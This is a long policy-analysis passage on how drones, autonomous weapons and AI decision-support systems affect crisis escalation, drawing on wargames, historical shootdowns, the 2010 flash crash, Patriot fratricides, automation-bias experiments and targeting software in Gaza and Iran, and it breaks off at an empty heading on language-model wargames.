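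Presidents have shown more restraint than the wargame teams that lost a crew. Soviet forces killed an American pilot over Cuba in October 1962, and Kennedy did not strike back. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people aboard. Nixon sent a naval force but ordered no attack. The players were planners advising a commander in a game with no opponent, and a president risking a real war may well reject such advice. If so, the real-world gap between drones and crewed aircraft is smaller than the game's result of zero out of four for drones and three out of three for crewed aircraft.

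Russia responded differently when Turkey shot down a drone and a crewed jet in 2015. The drone, shot down in October, had strayed from Syria. Western officials believed it was Russian, but Moscow said it had lost none. It could hardly have denied losing the Russian jet that Turkey shot down the next month, because the pilot had died. Russia retaliated by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

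### More shootdowns, milder replies

Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), extends the argument to how drones affect a whole crisis. Drones can gather intelligence that helps a state avoid a larger fight, a drone attack may offend the target's honour less, and a state that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate. He concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate, and that they add rungs to the escalation ladder.

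In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), Lin-Greenberg thinks that if the plane had been a drone, Moscow would have been too embarrassed to mention it and Washington would have kept quiet.

The other side also has more reason to shoot at an aircraft when it has no crew. Alnajar, of Kennesaw State University, notes in a review of the book that officers in one survey were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet. Similarly, NATO members usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. Drones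 can therefore increase the number of incidents, both because governments send more of them and because opponents shoot at them more freely.

One of the book's Israeli cases also shows how a drone incident can come to involve crewed aircraft. In February 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria. Israel destroyed it and sent jets to attack its control vehicle, and Syrian air defences shot down one of the jets. Both crew members survived, but Israel reportedly then destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. This fits the claim that crewed losses provoke harsher retaliation. But a drone started the sequence, and a state that sends pilots in response to drones gives up much of the protection that drones are supposed to provide.

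### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. An Iranian commander said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying nearby and that his forces had chosen not to fire at it.

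President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off that night. By his own account, he asked how many people would die, heard an estimate of 150, and decided that toll was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyber attack instead.

An analysis published by The World, an American public radio programme, credited the lack of a crew with keeping the shootdown from opening a wider war. That explanation is slightly too simple. Trump first approved a strike even though only a machine had been lost, and if his account is right, he changed his mind because of the number of Iranians it would kill. The lack of a crew mattered because it made 150 deaths look excessive. If an American pilot had died, the same estimate might not have stopped him.

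Events six months later support that reading. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iran-backed militia and bombed its bases two days later. After a crowd attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Using a drone kept American pilots safe but did not soften Iran's reaction to his death.

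### Counting incidents as well as escalations

Whether uncrewed weapons make escalation more or less common overall depends on a simple product:

*expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates*

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from data. The last column assumes that incidents do not influence one another.

| | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
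|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Uncrewed, lower estimate | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |
| Uncrewed, higher estimate | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | 70% |

With four times as many incidents, the uncrewed world is safer only if the chance of escalation per incident falls by more than a factor of four, to below 2.5%. A difference of one percentage point could therefore change the answer, and seven wargames cannot measure the chance that precisely. They also do not show how many incidents there will be. Alnajar similarly criticizes the book for never combining "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into an assessment of total violence, even though the book suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports.

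The chance that an incident leads to escalation may rise as incidents accumulate. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring harsher responses, especially from a state with a small fleet. Suppose the chance starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every incident. The first 20 incidents would produce about 0.4 expected escalations and the next 20 about 0.8, so an estimate based on the first 20 would understate the later risk by about half.

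Counting escalations also leaves out the people killed in incidents that stay small. Deadly drone attacks every week that never lead to war may be better than rare clashes between crewed forces that might, but people living near the border where the drones strike could reasonably disagree.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, counts at least three nuclear crises between India and Pakistan, in 1999, 2019 and 2025. The 2025 crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir.

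Both countries then sent many drones across the border. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which are related to the Harpy but can be steered by an operator. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. Both sides' figures are hard to check. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles, Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

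Some of this fits the theory. Neither government appears to have treated the loss of its drones as a reason for a larger attack, and drones let both show their publics they were acting without sending pilots over the border. But the drone phase did not keep the conflict at a low level, since missiles were hitting air bases within days.

The case is also a poor test because Lin-Greenberg's theory concerns drones that replace crewed aircraft, while India and Pakistan used drones alongside jets and missiles. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian jets on the first day, and India later admitted losing some aircraft without giving a number. Indian forces also attacked air-defence radars. A state that loses a radar has to worry about more than replacing it, because bombers may follow.

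The 2019 crisis also suggests that a captured pilot can help end a crisis, which the wargames missed. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. This made the crisis more dangerous at first, and India reportedly threatened missile strikes. But the capture also gave Pakistan something to offer, and returning the pilot two days later helped both governments step back. Returning a broken drone is unlikely to have the same effect.

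### Would AI really make war cheap?

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND consider six routes from AI to war, including the possibility that AI could make the barriers to aggression "appear lower". But the restraints they expect to prevent a major war do not depend on how much robots cost. Nuclear deterrence is probably the strongest of these restraints, because removing soldiers from the front does not protect cities from nuclear attack.

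The war in Ukraine is a good reason to distrust promises that machines will keep casualties low. British researchers estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have since come to rely on drones more than any army before them, yet both have still suffered enormous casualties. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns that technology can change the case for going to war if it makes conflict look swift, decisive or cheap. That belief can make war more likely even when it is false, because leaders act on the losses they expect before they learn what the losses will be.

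*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a more recent RAND report, advises the US military to look for ways to use AI to field forces in large numbers. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* (2026) describes one of the report's examples, in which 300 autonomous jets, able to destroy nine opponents for every jet lost, fight 950 simpler drones. The example uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War era in which a force's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The drones win with a score of 950², or 902,500, against the jets' 9 × 300², or 810,000.

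By the same formula, though, only about 300 of the 950 drones survive. The winning side has lost no aircrew, but it must replace two-thirds of its fleet before the next battle. If drones are cheap, two industrial powers may each simply buy more of them. A powerful state attacking a weak one doesn't face this buying competition, so its savings could be real.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

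The finding about the loss of a drone is the most likely to apply to autonomous weapons, because an autonomous drone, like a Predator, carries no crew. The loss of a mass-produced one should be even easier to accept.

A state might risk escalation to keep an adversary from recovering the wreckage of an autonomous weapon. Three of the four teams that lost a Predator thought Katunia could get sensitive technology from it, but they generally did not consider the technology sensitive enough to justify that risk. One officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft they could send in special forces or bomb the remains, at a high risk of escalation. An autonomous weapon may carry code that reveals what it attacks and how to fool it, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did, so its owner might care far more about losing the memory chip than the airframe.

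Autonomy could increase the number of incidents more than remote control has. A Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator for as long as it flies, so the number of trained crews limits how many a state can use at once. Replacing those crews with software would remove this limit, because software can be copied.

The wargames don't show what happens when an autonomous weapon kills people, because the Predator was unarmed and the only loss was American equipment. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias and hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria five days later. The owner of an autonomous weapon could say that the software had made a mistake. That might help both sides back down if the victim believed it, but the owner could also use the same excuse for a deliberate attack.

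In the MIT News article, Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of more autonomous drones as an open question. The restraint he observed came from people who had half an hour to argue, and Trump had time to ask how many would die. If machines on both sides can return fire within seconds, people may not have time to do either.

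## How automated forces can start or widen a clash that nobody ordered

If two hostile states keep armed drones near each other during a crisis, and both have set the drones to return fire without human approval, one drone's mistake could start an exchange of fire before either government knows about it. The extreme case is a flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which opposing automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. No flash war has been recorded, and the concern is based on an argument about how such systems would interact, a few accidents with older automatic weapons, a wargame, and the stock market crash that gave the idea its name.

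### From a false alarm to a real attack

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range while both governments fear that war is about to break out. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. It will sometimes mistake something else for an attack, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket's flame, a sudden move by the other side's drones, or a fault in its own sensors. Altmann and Sauer both belong to a committee of researchers that favours arms control for military robots.

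Sudden moves are especially hard to interpret when nobody has agreed how drones should behave around each other. A drone boat that swerves to avoid a collision may look as if it is about to ram. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a wargame run by two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution. A CNAS scholar concluded that the current rules of the road at sea and in the air are inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed craft.

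If country A's software mistakes a glint for a launch and fires, country B's sensors will detect the missile but not the glint. The missile could be the result of a malfunction, a reckless local commander's decision or the start of a planned attack. B's software can't contact A to find out, and the answer might not change its response, because the missile will arrive in seconds. B's drones then fire at the launcher. A is now under attack, and an officer who checks the data a minute later will find B's missiles in it. Officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War at least had some minutes to check them before anyone fired.

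Autonomous weapons may make a clash harder to stop. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), notes that a government often signals restraint by easing off, but that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking. Laird also expects the fear of a machine-speed attack to tempt states to strike first, which could start a war even if no machine had made a mistake.

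### Why separate tests miss the problem

In April 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook about flies reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon. Altmann and Sauer use this as an example of a runaway interaction between two programs. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed the price, worked out the programs' pricing rules. One bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one if someone ordered it.

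Either pricing program would have passed a test on its own. Against a competitor with a fixed price, the first would charge a little less, the second would charge 27% more, and neither would change its price again. When the two programs responded to each other, the price rose by about 27% each time both had updated. At one such cycle a day, a $40 book would pass $20 million in eight weeks.

Armed forces can test their drones against copies of their own software or guesses about an opponent's, but the opponent keeps its real software secret and can change it overnight. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody can test or train for interactions between opposing systems in advance, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise warns that systems which passed their own tests could still produce a catastrophe together. Altmann and Sauer's conclusion is a bit too strong, because some testing is possible.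 A military can simulate thousands of possible opponents, though only ones that somebody thought of, and it can sometimes read the code in a crashed drone, as in Ukraine.

Even forces on the same side can fail to foresee how their systems will interact. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards a group of allied warships. The American battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode. Both the chaff and the gun worked as intended, but the gun locked onto the chaff and fired, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

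### A minimal model of the exchange

The booksellers' arithmetic also works for two armed systems. Give each action an intensity, such as the number of missiles fired. A answers B's last action multiplied by a factor *a*, and B answers A's last action multiplied by a factor *b*. After each side has replied *n* times:

*intensity = starting intensity × (a × b)ⁿ*

The exchange grows if the product of the two factors is greater than one and fades if it is less than one. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who modelled arms races between the world wars, found a similar condition for when an arms race grows without limit.

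Take a factor of 1.2 on both sides and rounds of five seconds, with one reply per round. A person who needs a minute to intervene does so after 12 rounds, when the intensity is 1.2¹², or about 8.9 times the start. Other factors give very different results:

| A's factor | B's factor | Product | Intensity after 12 rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 8.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
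| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

One side can therefore calm the exchange alone, but only by responding with clearly less than it received. Replying in exact proportion is not enough if the other side overreacts. B also cannot look up A's factor in advance.

Slower replies greatly limit escalation. If each round takes ten seconds instead of five, only six replies fit in the minute, and the intensity triples rather than growing ninefold.

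Even a system designed to answer in kind will have a factor of 1.2 if it overestimates the incoming fire by a fifth. People make this mistake too. In a 2003 experiment, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues at University College London had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to match the force they had just felt. The force climbed quickly, because people feel their own push less than somebody else's.

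Purely defensive systems have a factor close to zero. When a Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile, the attacker loses only the missile it fired. The loop can run only if a system also shoots at the launcher, and Altmann and Sauer point out that some systems already target the source of incoming fire automatically. They also accept that the loop would not run against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

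The model crudely assumes that the factors never change, that one number captures everything that matters about an attack, that each side responds only to the other's last action, and that neither side runs out of resources. If the person in the example took five minutes to intervene, the formula would give an intensity more than 56,000 times the starting level, which no real forces could reach.

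Ammunition is the most obvious limit on the exchange. If the opening shot is one missile and each side has 16, both run out just before the minute is up. Range is another, because drones that have drifted apart or run low on fuel cannot reply. Programmers can also cap the number of missiles fired at a time. If A's system may fire no more than two, B answers with 2.4 on average, A fires two again, and the exchange continues without growing.

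These limits make an endless war between machines implausible, but they do less to prevent damage in the first minute. Leaders who learn of the clash only after the missiles have run out may find ships burning, and their response could escalate the conflict much further than the software did.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its previous close, then regained most of the loss within half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

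That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the figures from the official report. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. "Fundamental" sellers are those who were not just trading back and forth. Together they sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, 13 times as many as in the same minutes of the three previous days, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000.

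At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price started to recover. Five seconds was enough to break the loop, even though the program that had set off the fall kept selling until 2:51. The rest of the market did not recover at once, and some individual shares briefly traded for a penny after the pause.

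The trade that began the 2010 flash crash was worth $4.1 billion. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post by a private investor, raises the question of what a hostile country could do by spending $10 billion. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader working from his parents' house in London with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The next year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, though economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The same worry applies to autonomous weapons, since anyone who knows what a system reacts to can try to trigger it.

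The comparison between markets and war fails in several places. Battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have, as CNAS (2018) noted in a commentary on flash wars. The deeper reason, according to Altmann and Sauer, is that an authority above all the traders could impose a halt on them, while no such authority exists above states. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the strangest trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

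In other ways, automated weapons seem less likely than trading programs to set each other off. Trading programs connect to the same exchange and can act many times a second, all day. Weapons have to be within range, missiles take time to arrive, and in peacetime most weapons need a person's permission to fire. The crash is good evidence that reasonable automatic rules can combine badly, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen with weapons.

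### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen. The system can fire automatically or on the crew's order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 22 March the Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was attacking them and fired, killing both British airmen. American investigators blamed a failure in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly. They found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report.

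On 2 April a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, as FlightGlobal (2004) reported. The computers had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes that nobody gave the order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode when its crew was told to ready the launchers, and it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

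Between those two dates an American F-16 pilot realised that a Patriot radar on the ground was targeting his plane, mistook it for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further, but the incident contains most of the sequence that Altmann and Sauer fear. A machine's routine behaviour looked hostile, and the pilot had seconds to respond.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, because its batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. A system that mistakes only one flight in 4,000 for a missile would therefore raise about as many false alarms as true ones. The Board estimated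 that the 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

The Board also criticised how people used the system. It operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack but did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

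A person did decide to shoot down the Tornado, so human approval is a weak safeguard when that person has only seconds and can see only an icon. The shootdowns caused no international crisis because Britain and the United States were allies. If the Tornado had belonged to a country outside the war, its government would have lost two airmen and had only the US government's assurance that the shootdown was a mistake.

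### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which RAND tried to play out a clash between states. Yuna Wong, the lead author, summarised the set-up in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in a future East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons. The human players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used those settings to signal resolve.

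Junichi Fukuda gives a move-by-move account of a wargame in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank. In the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was old-fashioned and relied little on the system. American and Japanese ships then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only observed the exercise.

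China then baffled the Americans by following its AI's advice to send a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The blockade failed, and China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game.

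In the game, China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. The missiles caused damage and casualties, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. Play ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The first deaths ended that possibility, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". Lin-Greenberg's teams likewise recommended strikes only when a crew had died. In the RAND game, however, low-stakes attacks on machines led the two sides step by step to an attack on people.

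RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Fukuda's account suggests that confusion mattered more than speed. The one-ship blockade made no sense to the Americans, and China may have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship carried little risk. People made the decision to sink the submarine after several slower moves, so the escalation was serious but quite different from a flash war.

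Based on the game, RAND also judged that escalation is least likely where people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, which is roughly how the American and Japanese forces were set up. It judged escalation most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's setup. Yet the safer setup left the United States and Japan reacting to events, while China mostly chose when to escalate. A state that saw this result might well adopt China's setup despite the greater risk.

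All of this comes from one game in which the autonomous weapons were hypothetical, so the outcome depended on what the participants believed such weapons would do. Other players might have ignored the cargo ship. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games. Laird, whose essay makes similar arguments about speed and signalling, co-authored the report, so the essay and the report are not independent evidence.

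### How people respond to a machine's mistake

Whether an accident escalates depends on whether the victims believe it was an accident and, if they do, whether they still want to retaliate. Survey experiments have mostly studied other questions. *Algorithmic Aversion?* surveyed a large sample of Americans and found that their attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether they think the weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on how a weapon's degree of autonomy affects Americans' support for using force, their trust in the weapon, and how much they blame its operators when a mistake kills civilians.

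Most such experiments have used American respondents, and often terrorist targets, which may make approval look higher than it would be in a war between states. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* makes that criticism and examines public support in several countries, including how much the risk of hitting the wrong target affects it.

These results concern approval and blame, so they provide little direct evidence about retaliation. They do suggest that governments could have trouble explaining an accident. If the public accepts autonomous weapons only when it thinks they are reliable, a government has a reason to advertise their reliability, and it will then struggle to persuade a neighbour that one malfunctioned.

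On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. India did not explain for two days, then said a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused the launch. It later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not fire back. Its officers could see that no other missile had followed. An automated system programmed to fire back at any missile from India might have done so before it was clear whether a second one was coming.

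Pakistan's restraint fits the historical pattern. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there is no known case of an accidental war, and that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. The stray German bombs that fell on London in 1940 may have led to escalation, though Britain and Germany were already at war. But people handled nearly all of these accidents and had hours or days to think, so the record may be good partly because of the delay that automation would remove.

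### Would armed forces give up control?

Altmann and Sauer accept that commanders' fear of hitting their own troops encourages armed forces to keep people involved in decisions. Writing about nuclear operations, Horowitz and colleagues doubted that risk-averse government bureaucracies would quickly adopt machine learning for the most dangerous tasks. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly expects senior American officials to limit the use of autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can fully see how advanced AI models reach their outputs.

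The Patriot incidents support this view. After the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The deaths of three people on their own side were reason enough to do so without a treaty or a theory of escalation.

However, Iraq was firing few missiles, so those commanders could accept a slower Patriot with little added risk. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that a heavy attack would require more automation. An armed force facing hundreds of missiles or drones at once would have a strong reason to switch the automatic mode back on, just when a mistake would be most likely to provoke a response.

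Competition adds to the pressure to automate. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare, but conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a resulting spiral in which AI speeds up combat and faster combat makes AI more necessary, until people can no longer follow what is happening. This seems plausible for missile defence and air combat between drones, but less so for the decision to sink a ship in a tense strait, where a few minutes' delay usually does little harm and a mistake could be very serious.

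*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper by the American think tank CSIS, argues that writing on military AI concentrates on dangers such as flash wars and neglects how the technology might improve a state's bargaining position. A country with a better picture of the other side's forces might, for example, be less likely to mistake a patrol for an attack.

Automated weapons have hit the wrong targets, but there is no recorded case so far of a chain of automated responses between two states. One reason is that the most widely used automated systems shoot at incoming weapons, not at the people who launched them. On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israeli, American and other forces shot down nearly all of them, and Israel's government then took five days to decide on a limited strike in return.

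## AI systems that advise people on the use of force

Israel's government had time to think before it responded to Iran's attack in April 2024. Such time is a weaker safeguard if a decision-support system has already chosen the reports that ministers read and the options they compare. The system's influence is also harder to see than that of an automatic gun.

### How advice shapes a decision

A commander might use software that tracks 400 vehicles near a border. The software lists the ten it rates as most threatening and labels the first a missile launcher, with 87% confidence. It offers three responses: destroy the launcher, destroy the whole battery, or pull friendly troops back. A clock shows that the launcher will probably drive out of range in six minutes.

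Suppose an AI system searching for a launcher shows a commander three possible targets and estimates that six minutes remain to act. The commander may choose any of the three or none, but the system has filtered out 390 other vehicles, and the real launcher may be among them. The system also doesn't list the options of sending a drone for a second pass or telephoning the other side's headquarters. The deadline makes both seem impossible, though it may be only a guess. If the commander orders a strike and the target turns out to be a fuel truck, an inquiry will find that a person made the decision, even though the system had narrowed the choices.

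Automation bias can lead a commander to act on a wrong label from the software, which is an error of commission, or to ignore a dangerous vehicle because the software did not flag it, which is an error of omission.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, sorts military software using a model by the American fighter pilot John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Some systems collect and display sensor data, which affects the first two steps. Others propose courses of action, which also affects the third. The line between them seems blurry in the border example, because a display that shows ten vehicles out of 400 has already narrowed the decision.

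People can overrule a computer when it is wrong, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did with a false missile warning in 1983, but they can also overrule it when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. Researchers call this error algorithm aversion, the opposite of trusting software too much. Training people to distrust software would therefore prevent some deaths and cause others.

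### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each.

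In most rounds, the participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the suggestion was correct. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that included a suggestion.

Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of switching answers after an AI suggestion was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A high switching rate alone does not prove bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the tool well.

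In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This comparison separated good changes of answer from bad ones, using AI suggestions in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

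Those percentages overstate how well both groups did, because in many of the trials the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Reviewers would also let through any wrong suggestion that matched a mistake they had already made.

The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the study cannot show this because the cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier. The test also put no lives at risk, and ten rounds are weak evidence of how an officer would act in the third month of a war. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an army's procedures may direct its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, a danger that careful individuals cannot remove.

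### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli forces used Gospel, a system that recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which helped identify suspected members of armed groups. The dispute over Israel's target lists is about whether the reviewers were careless or the rules were permissive.

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, software that they said the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender produced, and the outlets reported that officers often checked only that the target was male. The military denied that it let software identify militants in this way. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

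Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They think Lavender's results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They make this judgment briefly in a footnote, without measurements. The Israeli military has published no record of how long reviews took. The officer may have described his own habit, one stage of a longer process or his unit's normal practice, so the typical review time remains unknown.

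A hypothetical example shows why the level of confidence matters. Suppose a strict setting produces 1,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a looser one produces 10,000 names, 15% of them wrong. Reviewers who catch nine out of ten mistakes would leave 5 people wrongly listed under the strict setting and 150 under the looser one. At ten minutes a name, the longer list would also take almost 1,700 hours to check. A commander who wants the list sooner needs more reviewers or shorter reviews, so a looser setting can itself lead to the hurried checks that the officers described.

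### Language models in military planning

The American armed forces have bought a lot of language-model software, but the public record shows much more about the contracts than about how the software is used. The clearest example in Drinkall's list of American programmes is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It is meant to draft operations plans and simulate possible courses of action, at first for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since gone to court over the Pentagon's response to the company's limits on military use.

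The largest known use of decision support in 2026 was in the American and Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. They describe Maven as combining computer vision, machine learning and data integration, so the war is good evidence that software can speed up targeting, but weak evidence about the advice language models give.

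Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. Before 2026, a team of twenty in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those staff would have had no say over a strike, but some might have noticed a mistake.

The near-interception of a Chinese ship that Biddle reported is the closest a language model is publicly known to have come to setting off a clash. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often commanders have chosen an option a language model drafted, so most of the evidence on what such models might recommend comes from games.

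### The first wargames with language models

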